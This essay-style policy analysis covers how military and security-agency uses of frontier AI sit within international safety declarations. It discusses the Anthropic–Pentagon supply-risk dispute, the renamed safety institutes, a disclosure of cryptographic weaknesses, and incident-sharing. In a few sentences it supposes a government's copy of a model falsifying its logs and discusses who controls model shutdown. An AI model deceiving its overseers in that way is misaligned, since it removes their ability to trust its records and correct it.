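In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, the company loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its AI model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

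The department's January 2026 strategy required AI contracts to allow any lawful use. On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that condition, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

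Anthropic went to court in San Francisco and Washington because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk that the law covers.

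Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review. No later ruling is easy to find, so the dispute may not be over. Anthropic has so far won its challenge to one designation and lost its challenge to the other.

The dispute is weaker evidence about frontier safety than it may appear, because it concerns what the department may do with a model, whereas the frontier declarations mainly concern whether the model itself is dangerous. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the department asked Anthropic to skip safety tests or hide an incident. The department also had a serious argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use their equipment.

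The international declarations on frontier AI do not address either of the prohibited uses, so the limits in this case existed only in a contract, and the customer was powerful enough to punish the company for keeping them. Other developers may now hesitate to put conditions on military sales, perhaps including conditions that matter for safety.

It also exposes a problem with shutdown mechanisms. In March 2026, according to WIRED, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic replied that it could not do so once the department was running the model. The Paris declaration treats a developer's ability to stop a model as a safety measure. A commander could see the same ability as a threat, so armed forces will probably prefer copies that only they can switch off. That need not be dangerous if they test and use their own shutdown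 procedures, but the declaration does not call for this.

### The safety institutes' move towards security

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Both institutes have since changed their names and moved closer to security policy.

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on freedom of speech. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research body.

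The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with companies and was to examine foreign models and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its assessment of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published that autumn, found that they performed worse than American ones and were easier to hijack.

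The British institute changed less than its new name suggests. It grew out of a government taskforce whose advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It also still studies loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend.

The American change went further, because the centre's new tasks gave more weight to competition with other countries and did not explicitly include loss of control. The international network linking such institutes also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris signatories want it to help make test results comparable across countries.

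These institutes look mainly for ways in which criminals or hostile states could misuse commercial models. More important for carve-outs, neither appears to have published an evaluation of a model used by its own country's armed forces. Closer ties with defence could make such evaluations easier, since more staff would have security clearances. They could also make publication less likely, because the institutes would depend on defence agencies for information.

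### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In the most recent case, Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before they told the public.

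The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the findings from the US government. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat.

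Both companies had signed the Paris declaration less than a month earlier, and their conduct is consistent with it. They disclosed that the capability exists but withheld the details that would help an attacker. Security researchers routinely do the same with software flaws to give people time to fix them. Publishing the methods immediately would probably have been reckless.

The findings reached governments through American channels. The United States briefed Britain, but public accounts do not show whether France, Canada or the other Paris signatories were also briefed before the announcement. Their networks may depend on the same algorithms. The declaration encourages companies and governments to share early warnings, but it does not specify who should be told first or how soon the others should be told.

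The NSA protects American networks and also intercepts foreign communications, so a weakness in other countries' encryption could be useful to it until they replace the algorithms. There is no evidence that it has used these findings that way, and its warning pushed American networks towards better protection. Still, other governments have to trust an agency that has an interest in delay, and none of the frontier declarations gives them another source of such warnings.

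### What security agencies contribute

Some tests are impossible without security agencies. A company testing whether its model can help build a nuclear weapon needs to compare the model's answers with secrets the company may not lawfully hold. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile. In August 2025 they announced a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into harmless and worrying ones, and was right about 96% of the time in preliminary tests. A rule that kept security agencies out of frontier safety would have prevented this work.

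Government testers have also found ordinary security flaws. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. A skilled intruder could have combined them with another attack to take control of the computer the agent was using, succeeding about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The fix benefited all users, including people with no connection to national security.

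Security agencies also bring urgency. An NSA warning can make network operators replace old encryption sooner than a declaration by heads of government would. Calling the work "security" may also keep a government involved when that government dislikes the word "safety". The Trump administration rejected much of its predecessor's approach to AI but kept the American institute's testing work under a new name.

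All of this supports cooperation between safety researchers and security agencies, but it does not by itself justify exempting the agencies' own models from safety commitments. An agency that is good at finding out what terrorists might do with a model can still fail to notice that its own copy falsifies logs.

A better defence of the present arrangement is that developers' duties may be enough. A company normally trains a frontier model once and adapts it for different customers, so careful training and testing protect all of them. Anthropic said that its Claude Gov models went through the same safety testing as its other models. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that allowed all lawful uses but kept the models on OpenAI's cloud. The company said it would keep control of its safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. If those terms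 work as described, OpenAI could still meet several Paris commitments during classified use.

This defence is convincing for training and reasonably convincing for testing. It is weaker when a customer changes the model, connects it to weapons or runs it on closed machines, because the company's earlier tests may no longer describe how the model behaves. It also depends on terms that the company and the customer can renegotiate, most of which the public cannot see. The Anthropic dispute shows that the customer may have more bargaining power.

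Agencies could report AI failures without revealing secret missions. In 1959 the US armed forces set up a system to exchange technical data about parts. Its successor, the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, lets agencies and contractors warn one another about faulty parts. A warning can identify a defective component without describing the mission on which it failed. A similar system for AI could let an intelligence service report that a model falsifies its logs without revealing what the service had asked it to read. None of the frontier declarations provides for such a system. The Paris signatories saw value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but did not commit to exploring or creating one.
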